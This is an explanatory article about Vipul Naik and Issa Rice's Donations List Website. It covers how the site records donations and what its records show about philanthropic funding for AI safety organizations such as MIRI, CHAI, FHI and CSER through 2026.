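# AI safety funding in Vipul Naik's Donations List Website

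## What the website records and how it is built

The Donations List Website is an open database of charitable donations. Vipul Naik started it in January 2017 and has built it since then with Issa Rice, whom he pays for the work. Each entry records who gave money to whom, how much and when. The donations support causes ranging from global health to bail reform, including AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Donors paid for much of that field's early growth.

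Naik runs several public data projects, including a tool for counting views of Wikipedia pages and a ledger of everything he pays his contractors. Rice began working for him in 2015, at first mostly writing content for sites such as Wikipedia and wikiHow. Both men took an early interest in effective altruism. Rice's *Effective altruism* defines it as a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways of improving the world. People in the movement tend to discuss their donations publicly, often with amounts and reasons, which gives a database like this far more to collect.

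The recipients include four research organizations that were prominent in the early years of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In January 2021, MIRI described its work as foundational mathematical research to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a good effect on the world. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the University of California, Berkeley. Its mission, as quoted in EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at the University of Oxford, studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI, until it closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, works on threats that could end or cripple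 civilization, including AI.

### From a gift to a database row

On 22 December 2018 Naik sent $500 to MIRI by bank transfer. Naik, in *Donation history*, lists the gift on his personal website with the others he has made since 2007. Pages of this kind, which a number of donors in the movement keep, are one raw material of the database. Sorted into the database's fields, the gift looks like this:

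| Field | Value for this gift |
|---|---|
| Donor | Vipul Naik |
| Recipient (the website's word is "donee") | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Amount, in current US dollars | 500 |
| Date | 22 December 2018 |
| Cause area | AI safety |
| Source | Naik's own account of the gift |

Even a gift this small takes some judgment to record. Naik made it on Rice's behalf, having offered him $500 a year for two years to give to a charity of his choice. Rice's own *Donation history* also lists the $500, under 2018, and adds that a matching campaign, the Double Up Drive, contributed another $500. Someone who copied both men's pages without comparing them would count the gift twice, and someone who used only Naik's page would miss the match.

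The source field lets readers look up details that the numbers don't show. For example, Rice meant the $500 mostly as thanks for work that MIRI had already done. He was less sure about MIRI's future because it had adopted a policy of not disclosing its research by default, and he doubted that it still had as much use for extra money as before.

Foundations need a different method because a single one may publish hundreds of grants, so Rice writes scripts for them. His instructions in *public welfare foundation*, a code repository for that foundation's grants, show the steps. The user first sets the range of pages to read on the foundation's website. One script downloads the grants table from those pages into a plain spreadsheet file, and another turns the file into commands that insert rows into the database. Such scripts break easily. When the foundation redesigned its website, the old processing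 script became useless and Rice had to write a new one, which is partly why keeping a database like this current takes more work than filling it once.

The website stores its rows in a MySQL database, a common type in which tables can refer to one another. Naik keeps the code in a public repository, along with either the data or the code that generates it, so an outsider can in principle rebuild the website and check an entry against its source. The figures for some individual donors have been checked further. For example, the website's figures for Peter Hurford, a donor in the effective altruism movement, were last compared on 21 January 2019 with the totals he publishes by year and by recipient.

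"Current" dollars are not adjusted for inflation, so a dollar from 2015 and a dollar from 2021 count the same in a total, although the earlier one bought more. Gifts in other currencies need converting, and the dollar amount depends on the exchange rate and on who paid the fees. In March 2019, for example, Naik gave 3,200 pounds to the EA Hotel, a project in England that houses people working on effective altruism, which cost him $4,306.41.

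### Pages, views and the cause area filter

The website generates its pages from the rows, so the $500 gift belongs on a page for Naik as donor, a page for MIRI as recipient, and a page for the pair. The pair pages are the most useful for questions about a funder's relationship with an organization. Rice's tutorial, *Donations List Website*, uses Open Philanthropy and MIRI as its example. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The pair's page lists all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, along with documents that mention both. The donor page for Open Philanthropy also has a table of the disclosures that Open Philanthropy used to publish with its grants. No other donor had such a table when Rice wrote the tutorial.

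Some organizations both receive donations and pass money on. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on risks to humanity's survival, has one page as a recipient and another as a donor. This lets readers see each transfer, but it also means that the same dollar can appear in two rows, once when the organization receives it and again when the organization donates it.

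Another type of page covers people and organizations that influence where others donate, which the website calls "influencers". The main example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much money its recommendations have moved to the charities it favours. On GiveWell's influencer page, a reader can compare the amount it claims with the amount recorded by the donors and the charities themselves. GiveWell was the only organization for which Naik and Rice had entered such claims at the time of the tutorial. Others, such as the grantmaker Chloe Cockburn, had a page listing the donations they had influenced but no claimed total for comparison. Rice influenced the $500 gift in this sense by choosing where Naik's money went.

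The main page shows the top 30 donors, recipients and cause areas by default. Visitors can also choose to see every donation, or use the individual-scale view, which excludes foundations and other group donors. Gifts from individual people would otherwise be hard to see among the large foundations' grants.

The cause area filter is the most important tool for finding AI safety donations. Adding "cause_area_filter=AI+safety" to a page's address (the plus sign stands for a space) leaves only the donations whose cause area contains those words. The filter works on the main page, where it shows AI safety donations from everyone, and on a donor's page, where it separates, for example, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from its grants for farm animals. It is a plain text search, and Rice notes that typing "chicken" finds every donation with that string anywhere in its cause area label. He adds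 that a search pattern can match either "AI safety" or "chicken".

The results of a text search depend on the cause labels, which Rice said he and Naik had assigned in a "somewhat ad hoc manner". The same cause appeared under different wordings, and Rice called the hierarchy of causes a mess. Some gifts can't be labelled by cause when they are made. On the day of the MIRI donation, Naik also put $500, again on Rice's behalf, into a $500,000 donor lottery, in which one winner decides where the whole pot goes. Rice had a 0.1 percent chance of winning, and nobody could know what cause the money would serve until after the draw.

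A much larger sum, about $20.9 billion, has no proper label because its cause area is still "FIXME", a programmer's note for something to be done. The whole database therefore contains records of tens of billions of dollars, most of it unconnected with AI. The tutorial names the Gates, Ford, Hewlett and Arnold foundations among the donors covered, and grants on their scale far exceed what philanthropists gave to AI safety in those years. So at most a small part of the "FIXME" money can be for AI safety, though the filter would miss any that is.

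Recipient pages have no cause area filter, on the assumption that most recipients work on a single cause. This is a fair assumption for MIRI and CHAI, and leaving out the filter means that a mislabelled gift still appears on the recipient's page. The assumption is less accurate for FHI and CSER, which also studied dangers other than AI. The total on each of their pages covers the whole organization, and some of that money may have paid for work on pandemics or on risk in general.

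### Which donations get in

To be included, a donation must interest Naik, and the donor or recipient must have announced it publicly or given permission to share it. The listed donors include both large foundations and individuals. Most of the individuals come from effective altruism and the neighbouring rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning who met largely through the forum LessWrong.

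The first part of the rule excludes private gifts, and therefore donors who don't disclose their giving. The second means that the database reflects one person's interests, so it should not be treated as a sample of all giving. Because of both limits, a donor's absence from the database is not evidence that the donor gave nothing.

The website can also miss small gifts that the recipient has announced publicly. In May 2021, CHAI thanked its supporters in *Spring Donations* (2021) for $2,330 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to good causes, and for $17,746 from other donors through its online donation page. The website's page for CHAI has no entry below $20,000, so it lacks both. The $17,746 would have been hard to enter anyway, because each row needs a donor and CHAI did not name the people who gave it. Both amounts are very small compared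 with the grants that sustain a research center.

The database also omits most university and government money. That matters for CHAI, CSER and the now-closed FHI, which were all set up within universities and could draw on staff, buildings and public research grants that no philanthropist announced. The salaries AI companies pay their own safety researchers are excluded because they are not donations.

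Naik did not count payments to contract workers as donations, because the payer gets work that he directly controls in return. He noted that tax authorities generally take the same view. Hurford's own list does include money that went to contract workers for tasks Hurford had sponsored. Naik also left out his own spending on contract work, which had reached about $75,000 by January 2018. Under Hurford's definition, Naik would have been a much larger donor than his own list suggests.

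The records for large donors can be incomplete for technical reasons. Some of the Gates Foundation's grants appear in machine-readable form in a shared international register of aid spending, and Rice called those easy to process. The rest were hard to collect individually. He also described the schedule for updating donors already in the database as "somewhat arbitrary", so the records for different donors may end at different dates.

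### An unfinished database

By early 2018 several people had done similar work as one-off projects. Ryan Carey had analysed Open Philanthropy's grants, and Michael Dickens had compiled a list of where some people in and around effective altruism donated in 2017. Rice thought the website, or an improved version of it, would do all of this in one place and keep it up to date. The website does bring the data together, but updates have fallen behind, and the AI safety records become sparse after about 2021.

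Naik publishes his payments to Rice task by task, which gives a rough idea of when the work happened. Payments for the website came to $1,645 in 2017 (of which Hurford paid $645), $2,007 in 2018, $422 in 2019, $142 in 2020, $70 in 2021 and $36 in 2022. There were none in 2023 or 2024. In May 2025 Rice earned $10.92 for 57 minutes spent closing a security hole. About 84 percent of the $4,333 total dates from 2017 and 2018. These figures understate the effort because they exclude Naik's own hours and Rice's general stipends, which the ledger does not tie to any project ($17,654 in 2017 alone).

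In his *Donation history*, Naik regretted making fewer updates in 2020 than he had hoped, and in September 2022 he planned to work "a lot more in 2023" on bringing the website up to date. The official target has also slipped. Rice's tutorial gave the end of December 2019 as the launch date. Later notices on the website gave July 2026, and then July 2027, as the end of the first round of development.

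Until then, the website carries a warning that its data are preliminary and not fully vetted, along with a request that everyone who shares a link pass the warning on. On his personal page, Naik calls the website "preliminary, un-vetted, use-at-your-own-risk".

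## Who funded CHAI, MIRI, FHI and CSER

CHAI's page on the website lists seven donations from three donors, totaling $18,052,796. The page is short enough to check by hand, so it is a good first test of the website's data, which nobody has fully vetted.

| Donor | Donations on the website | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $11,355,246; $5,555,550; $200,000 | $17,110,796 | 94.8% |
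| Jaan Tallinn | $799,000; $20,000 | $819,000 | 4.5% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $75,000; $48,000 | $123,000 | 0.7% |

Tallinn is a programmer who made his money from Skype and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. The Long-Term Future Fund is part of EA Funds, a set of pooled funds whose managers decide where donations go.

Two grants from one funder supplied 94 percent of the money recorded for CHAI. The larger, $11.4 million, is 63 percent of the total and raises the mean of the seven donations to $2.58 million, while the median is only $200,000. The other five average $228,400. Neither the mean nor the median describes a typical gift very well, since no donation on the page falls between $799,000 and $5.6 million.

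EA Forum has nearly the same totals as of June 2022. It lists just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little more than $120,000 from EA Funds. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both sets of figures probably come from the funders' own announcements. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, recommenders propose grants, which donors, chiefly Tallinn, then pay for. EA Forum's editors credited these grants to the fund, while Naik and Rice credited them to Tallinn, so adding the two amounts together would count most of his money twice. The remaining gap of about $40,000 is too small to affect the shares, as are the small gifts that CHAI announced in spring 2021, which come to 0.1 percent of the page's total.

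### MIRI and its anonymous donors

MIRI had a much wider group of donors. Its *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, counts 4,813 contributors over the organization's history and names those who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition. For comparison, riceissa's *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (2018), which Rice posted under his username on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains a partial export of the website's totals for each pair of donor and recipient. The export covers mostly individuals and has no rows for Open Philanthropy.

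| Donor to MIRI | Website export, July 2018 | MIRI's list, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | no row | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $802,136 | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | no row | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $604,500 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 | $1,101,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no row | $788,994 |
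| Jed McCaleb | $631,137 | $773,137 |

Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and McCaleb developed the currency systems Ripple and Stellar. The investor Peter Thiel funds the Thiel Foundation.

The totals for the Thiel Foundation and some smaller donors, such as Christian Calderon ($367,574) and the charity Raising for Effective Giving ($204,167), are the same in both columns to the dollar. Naik and Rice almost certainly copied these totals from an earlier version of MIRI's list, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The copied totals also follow MIRI's practice of crediting donors with any matching funds their gifts attracted. The row for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, looks wrong. The export has $252, while an earlier version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* has $250,252. The difference of exactly $250,000 suggests that a single grant is missing from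 either the database or Rice's selection.

Open Philanthropy's own grant pages, which are a better test, list five grants to MIRI totaling $14,756,250. That is within $1,800 of the $14,758,050 in the earlier version of MIRI's list. The 2026 figure is about $1.17 million higher, so some further support must have followed. The first grant was $500,000 in 2016, made "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". By the time of the second, $3.75 million in 2017, an outside review had made the case for MIRI's work look more robust to Open Philanthropy's staff, and Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. The other three were $150,000 to help programmers retrain for AI safety work, $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020.

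The donors named on MIRI's 2026 list gave about $39.8 million in total, of which Open Philanthropy gave 40 percent, far below its 95 percent share at CHAI. The 40 percent figure overstates Open Philanthropy's share of all donations to MIRI because the list leaves out donors who did not want to be named.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* ranks its largest contributors without giving amounts, and lists "an anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2018 and 2021" first, ahead of Open Philanthropy. MIRI's announcements give the amounts. MIRI (2018) reported $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who lived in Canada. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a gift of 3,001 MKR, a cryptocurrency token, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021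 to 2024 and the rest from 2025. The two gifts total about $16.6 million, roughly $0.7 million more than Open Philanthropy's total.

MIRI's accounts conflict over who gave it $1.01 million in 2017. The 2021 announcement credits the same donor with this earlier gift, which MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) says arrived on 30 May, but the ranking attributes it to a different investor. The ranking is more likely to be right, since the label "#2" in 2018 also implies two people. Either way, the total barely changes because the 2017 and 2018 gifts differ by only about $10,000.

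The website's July 2018 export lists no anonymous donor to MIRI, although this donor's 2017 gift had been public for a year by then. The database could have included the gift, since the export lists $39,000 from "Anonymous" to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The 2018 and 2021 gifts came after the export, so it doesn't show whether Naik and Rice added them later. If they kept relying on MIRI's list of named contributors, they would have had to add both gifts separately, using MIRI's announcements.

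The anonymous gifts that MIRI has announced since 2017 total about $20.5 million, including $2.9 million in early 2026. Adding them to the named contributions lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 26 percent. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the latest of these gifts arrived alongside $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders. He is not on either of MIRI's contributor lists. Counting his gift with Open Philanthropy's grants raises their total to about $25.9 million, well above the anonymous investor's.

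### FHI and CSER

FHI's funding looks more like CHAI's. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's grants at over $20 million as of July 2022, based on the funder's database, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at nearly $250,000. The ratio is about 80 to 1. FHI had other donors, including Tallinn, whom Fortune (2020) described as a prominent one.

In October 2018, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, promised FHI up to £13.3 million, then about $17 million. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), this was the largest donation ever made to Oxford's philosophy faculty. The donors committed £6 million up front and set aside the rest for recruiting staff.

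The Oxford Martin School, part of the University of Oxford, funded FHI from its founding in 2005 until 2015. The website would not include this support, as it omits most university money. A reader who saw only the donations could easily conclude that Open Philanthropy had paid for nearly all of FHI's work.

The cause labels can hide grants here too. Open Philanthropy put a $3,121,861 grant for FHI's research scholars under "Global Catastrophic Risks", along with $30,000 for a survey of economists. If the website keeps that wording, a search for "AI safety" will miss both grants. It is safer to start from FHI's recipient page, even though its total includes work on other dangers. The July 2018 export lists individual gifts as small as $23.74, as well as $120,000 from Gordon Irlam, who mostly supported global health and anti-poverty groups.

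The website's export has no row for CSER. The centre thanks its benefactors in *Support us* without giving amounts. An early CSER funding update also omits amounts but introduces individual sponsors, including a Mr Wage, who worked in finance, and a Ms Elenowitz, who managed an investment fund. The only available figure comes from the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, which records over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as of June 2022. Tallinn co-founded CSER and is that fund's main donor, so he was probably an important source of money. These records don't give CSER's total funding, so nobody can calculate Open Philanthropy's share from them.

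### What individuals and EA Funds added

Individual donors mattered most before the large grants began. MIRI dates its founding to 2000, sixteen years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to it, and its list of past supporters includes many people who gave tens of thousands of dollars. CSER's early sponsors partly funded staff to write grant applications and raise money, so a fairly small gift could help bring in larger sums from elsewhere.

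They also paid for projects too small to interest a foundation. The export shows that six donors gave a total of about $16,000, none more than $5,000 each, to the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research in teams. A large grantmaker with few staff can easily overlook a project of that size, or a person who needs money within weeks. Individuals who know the people involved can decide faster.

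Most of the big individual donors also supported causes other than AI. In the 2018 export, Buterin's $802,136 to MIRI is smaller than his $1 million to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and his $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation, which studies ageing. In May 2021 he sent MIRI Ethereum currency worth $4,378,159 without prior notice, which makes up four fifths of his total on MIRI's list. Donors whose wealth is in cryptocurrency can give far more in good years than in bad ones, and MIRI suggested the weak market of late 2025 as one reason its fundraiser fell short of its target. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to that fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money.

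The Long-Term Future Fund contributed modestly to these organizations. Its two grants to CHAI average $61,500. More than half of the $788,994 it gave MIRI came from one grant of $489,000, which Nick Beckstead recommended in 2018 as he was stepping down as the fund's administrator. He intended it chiefly to make MIRI's staff and organization more efficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its money more widely. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in an online catalogue of grants, links to 466 other grants from the fund, including $55,000 for a group called Orthogonal. These pooled funds added little to the totals at CHAI and MIRI, but they could matter a lot to a recipient with no other funder.

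The ranking of donors also depends on whether Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute, which is not one of the four organizations, counts as AI safety funding. The institute's *Finances* describes a "large and unconditional donation", and press reports have valued it in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to CHAI, MIRI and FHI total roughly $53 million. Buterin ranks far above Open Philanthropy on these records if the whole gift counts, but without it, his $5.4 million to MIRI is about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's total.

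The gift could be counted as AI safety funding because the institute has supported the field since its early days, when Elon Musk paid for its first programme of academic grants on AI safety. But the institute also works on other catastrophic risks, and the gift was not restricted to any cause. Counting only what the institute later spent on AI would be more accurate, but that requires its spending records.

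### When money passes through several hands

Rice once used the database to look for indirect funding of MIRI by Open Philanthropy. He first searched for organizations that had received Open Philanthropy grants and had also donated to MIRI, and then for people who worked at such organizations and gave to MIRI themselves. For the second search, he combined the donations data with AI Watch, his own database of who holds which positions in AI safety.

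His query, posted as riceissa (2018), found 32 people. Nineteen of them matched only because they had held positions at MIRI, which was an Open Philanthropy recipient. A MIRI employee who donates part of a salary back may be returning Open Philanthropy's money, which adds nothing to what MIRI had already received. The other 13 had positions elsewhere, and their gifts to MIRI total $879,877 in the July 2018 export. Tallinn gave $604,500 of this. He is among the 13 because of his roles at organizations such as the Future of Life Institute, but he could have donated without a salary from them.

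That leaves $275,377 from 12 people. Open Philanthropy had by then awarded MIRI at least $4.25 million directly, so even if all of the 12 people's money had started as Open Philanthropy grants, it would have equaled only about 6 percent of the direct funding. The true amount that came indirectly from Open Philanthropy is probably much lower. The query does not check whether people gave while they held the positions, or whether a grant paid their salaries.

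Money that passes through organizations is harder to trace, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the best example. Rice's query includes it as an Open Philanthropy recipient, and it had given MIRI $200,000 by July 2018. MIRI now lists $1,101,000 from it. The initiative pooled money from Open Philanthropy and other donors, so nobody can say whose money went to MIRI unless a donor restricted it. At most, if all $1.1 million had come from Open Philanthropy, its share of MIRI's named contributions would rise from 40 to 43 percent.

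Sometimes an intermediary hides the final recipient instead. In 2021, McCaleb gave $17,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI. Longterm Wiki records that the money came from a Survival and Flourishing Fund round and went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the receiving charity. A database with one field for the donor and one for the recipient can easily leave such a gift off FHI's page. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists another grant that could be missed in the same way. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's running costs through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK.

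## How the yearly totals changed and what distorts them

A yearly total on the website depends on what donors gave that year, how Naik and Rice dated each grant, and whether they had brought the donor's records up to date. No saved copy of the website's AI safety totals by year seems to be public, and the grants described so far are too few to rebuild them. But other entries show how much dating and out-of-date records can distort a total, and estimates by other people give a rough history of the field's funding.

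### Grants that cover several years

The website lists CHAI's largest grant as a single donation of $11,355,246 in 2021. The grant was for five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* and Open Philanthropy's own page. Spread evenly, it comes to about $2.27 million a year. The website's figure is also out of date, because the funder revised the grant to $11,955,246 in April 2024, which raises the yearly average to about $2.39 million.

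Open Philanthropy's other two grants to CHAI also covered more than one year. The $5,555,550 grant that launched the center was for five years (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*), and the $200,000 grant was for two (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*). The table compares the totals by award date with the totals when the grants are spread evenly over their terms. It uses the website's amounts and assumes each grant began in the month it was awarded, so the actual payments may have differed somewhat.

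| Year | By award date | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.56 million | $0.46 million |
| 2017 | 0 | $1.11 million |
| 2018 | 0 | $1.11 million |
| 2019 | $0.20 million | $1.13 million |
| 2020 | 0 | $1.21 million |
| 2021 | $11.36 million | $3.00 million |
| Each year from 2022 to 2025 | 0 | $2.27 million |

Spreading each grant evenly over the years it covers shows that Open Philanthropy supported CHAI steadily and roughly doubled that support when it renewed the first grant. Counting the grants by award date instead makes it look as if Open Philanthropy gave CHAI almost nothing after 2016, gave it a huge sum in 2021 and then stopped. Award dates are better for studying when a funder made its decisions, but they are a poor guide to what a recipient could spend in a given year.

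The notes on a donation sometimes give the period it covers, but the yearly totals aren't adjusted for this. For example, Naik lists a $350,000 Gates Foundation grant to Ark for international education work. The grant ran from 23 April 2017 to 29 April 2018. The whole amount counts towards 2017, although splitting it evenly by day would put about $112,000 in 2018.

A few big grants can also distort the totals for a whole field. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis on the EA Forum, fits a straight line to the funder's yearly AI totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The totals rose by an average of $9.3 million a year, but the correlation between year and amount was only 0.65. With seven data points, chance would produce a correlation that strong more than one time in ten. Some of the scatter probably comes from multi-year grants that are counted in a single year. The 107 individual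 grants showed no clear trend in size, which suggests that Open Philanthropy's AI funding grew because it made more grants rather than larger ones.

### When the updates stop

The website's total for global health fell almost 99 percent, from $2.80 billion in 2017 to $37 million in 2019, and was zero for both 2022 and 2023. Donors kept funding global health in those years, so the website must have stopped recording their donations.

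The missing donor is most likely the Gates Foundation. Naik and Rice took its grants from the shared international register of aid spending. The grants were so large that *Openbook*'s builders, who relied mostly on Naik's data for their own website, removed some of them because they "dominated the data". The foundation was still sending data to the register every quarter, according to Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index 2020* (2020), which rates donors on their openness. Neither Naik nor Rice seems to have said that the Gates imports stopped, so this remains an inference, but few other donors on the website could account for a gap of more than $2.7 billion. Multi-year grants may have made the drop look steeper by inflating the 2017 total.

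Updating the website mainly took time and money. Rice wrote that he and Naik had a list of steps for doing it and that most donors were "pretty straightforward". A reader of his tutorial warned that the website would need a lot of ongoing attention and asked whether the two would look for funding. Rice answered that they had not sought any beyond Naik's own money.

The same problem affects the website's AI safety totals. Open Philanthropy alone gave roughly $46 million to the field in 2023 and more in 2024, but the website has few records for those years. Any decline in these totals after 2021 would mostly be due to Naik and Rice entering less data.

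Newer projects have had similar gaps. A visitor to the *EA grants database* pointed out that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own page for farm animal welfare listed later ones. The developer then fixed the problem. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data*, another compilation, hoped that an apparent drop in GiveWell's grants was "just a timing or reporting issue".

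Some drops are real, and a second source can help identify them. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from Manifund, a platform where people publicly raise money for projects. EA Funds' grants database and its separate chart of payouts both show that the fund made 20 grants totaling $1,156,340 in 2025, so missing records are unlikely to explain the drop. EA Funds closed the fund in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

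### Independent estimates from 2017 to 2024

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. For 2019, the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million. That figure covers only money from effective altruism and draws on Open Philanthropy's grants database, so a few large grants could have raised it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. The field clearly grew between 2017 and 2019, but we can't conclude from these figures that it grew more than fourfold, because they don't count the same thing.

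Stephen McAleese's estimate for 2024 is more detailed. He counted $111.2 million in grants for research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, excluding work on issues such as privacy, fairness and jobs. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this, or 57 percent. The next largest amounts were $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant program. The Future of Life Institute gave about $5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million.

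Open Philanthropy's 57 percent share is approximate. It helped to pay for the National Science Foundation's program and has been a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, so it contributed more than the amount listed under its name. On the other hand, McAleese listed $19.86 million for all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants, while Manifund reports that the fund's own chart now shows $41 million. If two thirds of the $41 million went to AI safety, the same proportion as in McAleese's data, Open Philanthropy's share would be about 51 percent.

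What is included affects the totals even more. Before most of the 2024 grants were public, a reader of McAleese's work projected $189 million for the year. The projection included $30 million for safety work inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government task force, both of which McAleese's total leaves out. The reader also assumed that the Future of Life Institute would give $30 million, six times McAleese's later estimate.

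### Funding in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Coefficient Giving was giving several times as much as McAleese had counted for all funders combined in 2024. The figures below are from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
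| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Four others | none counted | $166 million |
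| Sum of the rows | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The other four are Astralis, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund. Astralis gave money before 2026, but the bulletin has no figure for its 2025 donations.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 sum. Its $409 million combines two of its funds, the smaller of which, at $85 million, covers global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, Coefficient Giving's share is 67 percent. Its own published figure for technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025 is $351 million, which would make the share 69 percent.

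The largest funder's share rose from 57 percent in 2024 to around 70 percent in 2025, partly because the two figures cover different funders. Manifund's table, for example, omits the National Science Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. Four funders appear in both sets of figures: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. Among these four, the largest funder's share rose from 77 to 91 percent, so the increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

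Adding the rows together counts some money twice. In 2025 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money for urgent grants, made $1.75 million in grants through Manifund, so both rows include that money. The fund publishes no yearly totals, and its $15 million figure is a rough estimate of the kind that Manifund's *Trace* uses for funders that don't report their donations. The 2026 column has more overlap because Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund are all paying into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps donors choose grants together.

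Multi-year grants distort these newer figures as well. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. That is about $8.5 million a year, but the whole grant counts towards the 2025 total.

If the forecasts for 2026 hold, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 54 percent, even though its donations will more than double. The two largest forecasts are uncertain because the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

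Shares by organization also understate how much of the money comes from Moskovitz, who gives outside Coefficient Giving too. In 2026 he became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second donor. He is paying $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended in its main round, and Tallinn is paying the rest. A table based on the names on the grants will list this money and Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI outside Coefficient Giving's row, where a reader could easily mistake them for independent support.

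### Grants missing from the funders' own lists

Naik and Rice's scripts copy what funders publish, so even a fully updated site would miss grants that a funder leaves off its list. Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for an organization called Resolution in July 2026, but still had not included the grant in its public database by 1 November. Manifund names two more omissions: over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

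These three grants total at least $240 million. The two Coefficient Giving funds in Manifund's count listed 88 grants for 2026, worth $286.9 million. If all three missing grants belong to 2026, the public lists included only a little over half of the known grant money.

Existing entries can change too. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, which suggests that staff had moved some grants to another year or category. Late additions raise totals. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 total rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million over two weeks in October, when EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter, but this was still below the $1.52 million already on the payout chart for the year. Recent years therefore tend to look too low in any copy of these databases, even one made the day before.

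Older gaps can also persist. EA Funds' database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million over the Long-Term Future Fund's whole history. The payout chart has 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so about 14 percent of the money is missing from the database. The Gates Foundation's *Committed Grants Database* includes a similar warning and refers users to the foundation's tax filings for the definitive list of grants.

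## Who has used the data and what came of it

Rice was one of the first people to use the website's records, despite their gaps. He runs AI Watch and Org Watch, a version of AI Watch that also covers other causes. Donation records contain the names of many people in a field, so the website sped up his data collection for both. He had also been curious about where people such as Buterin and the pseudonymous writer Gwern donated, and he knew of no other standard list of their donations.

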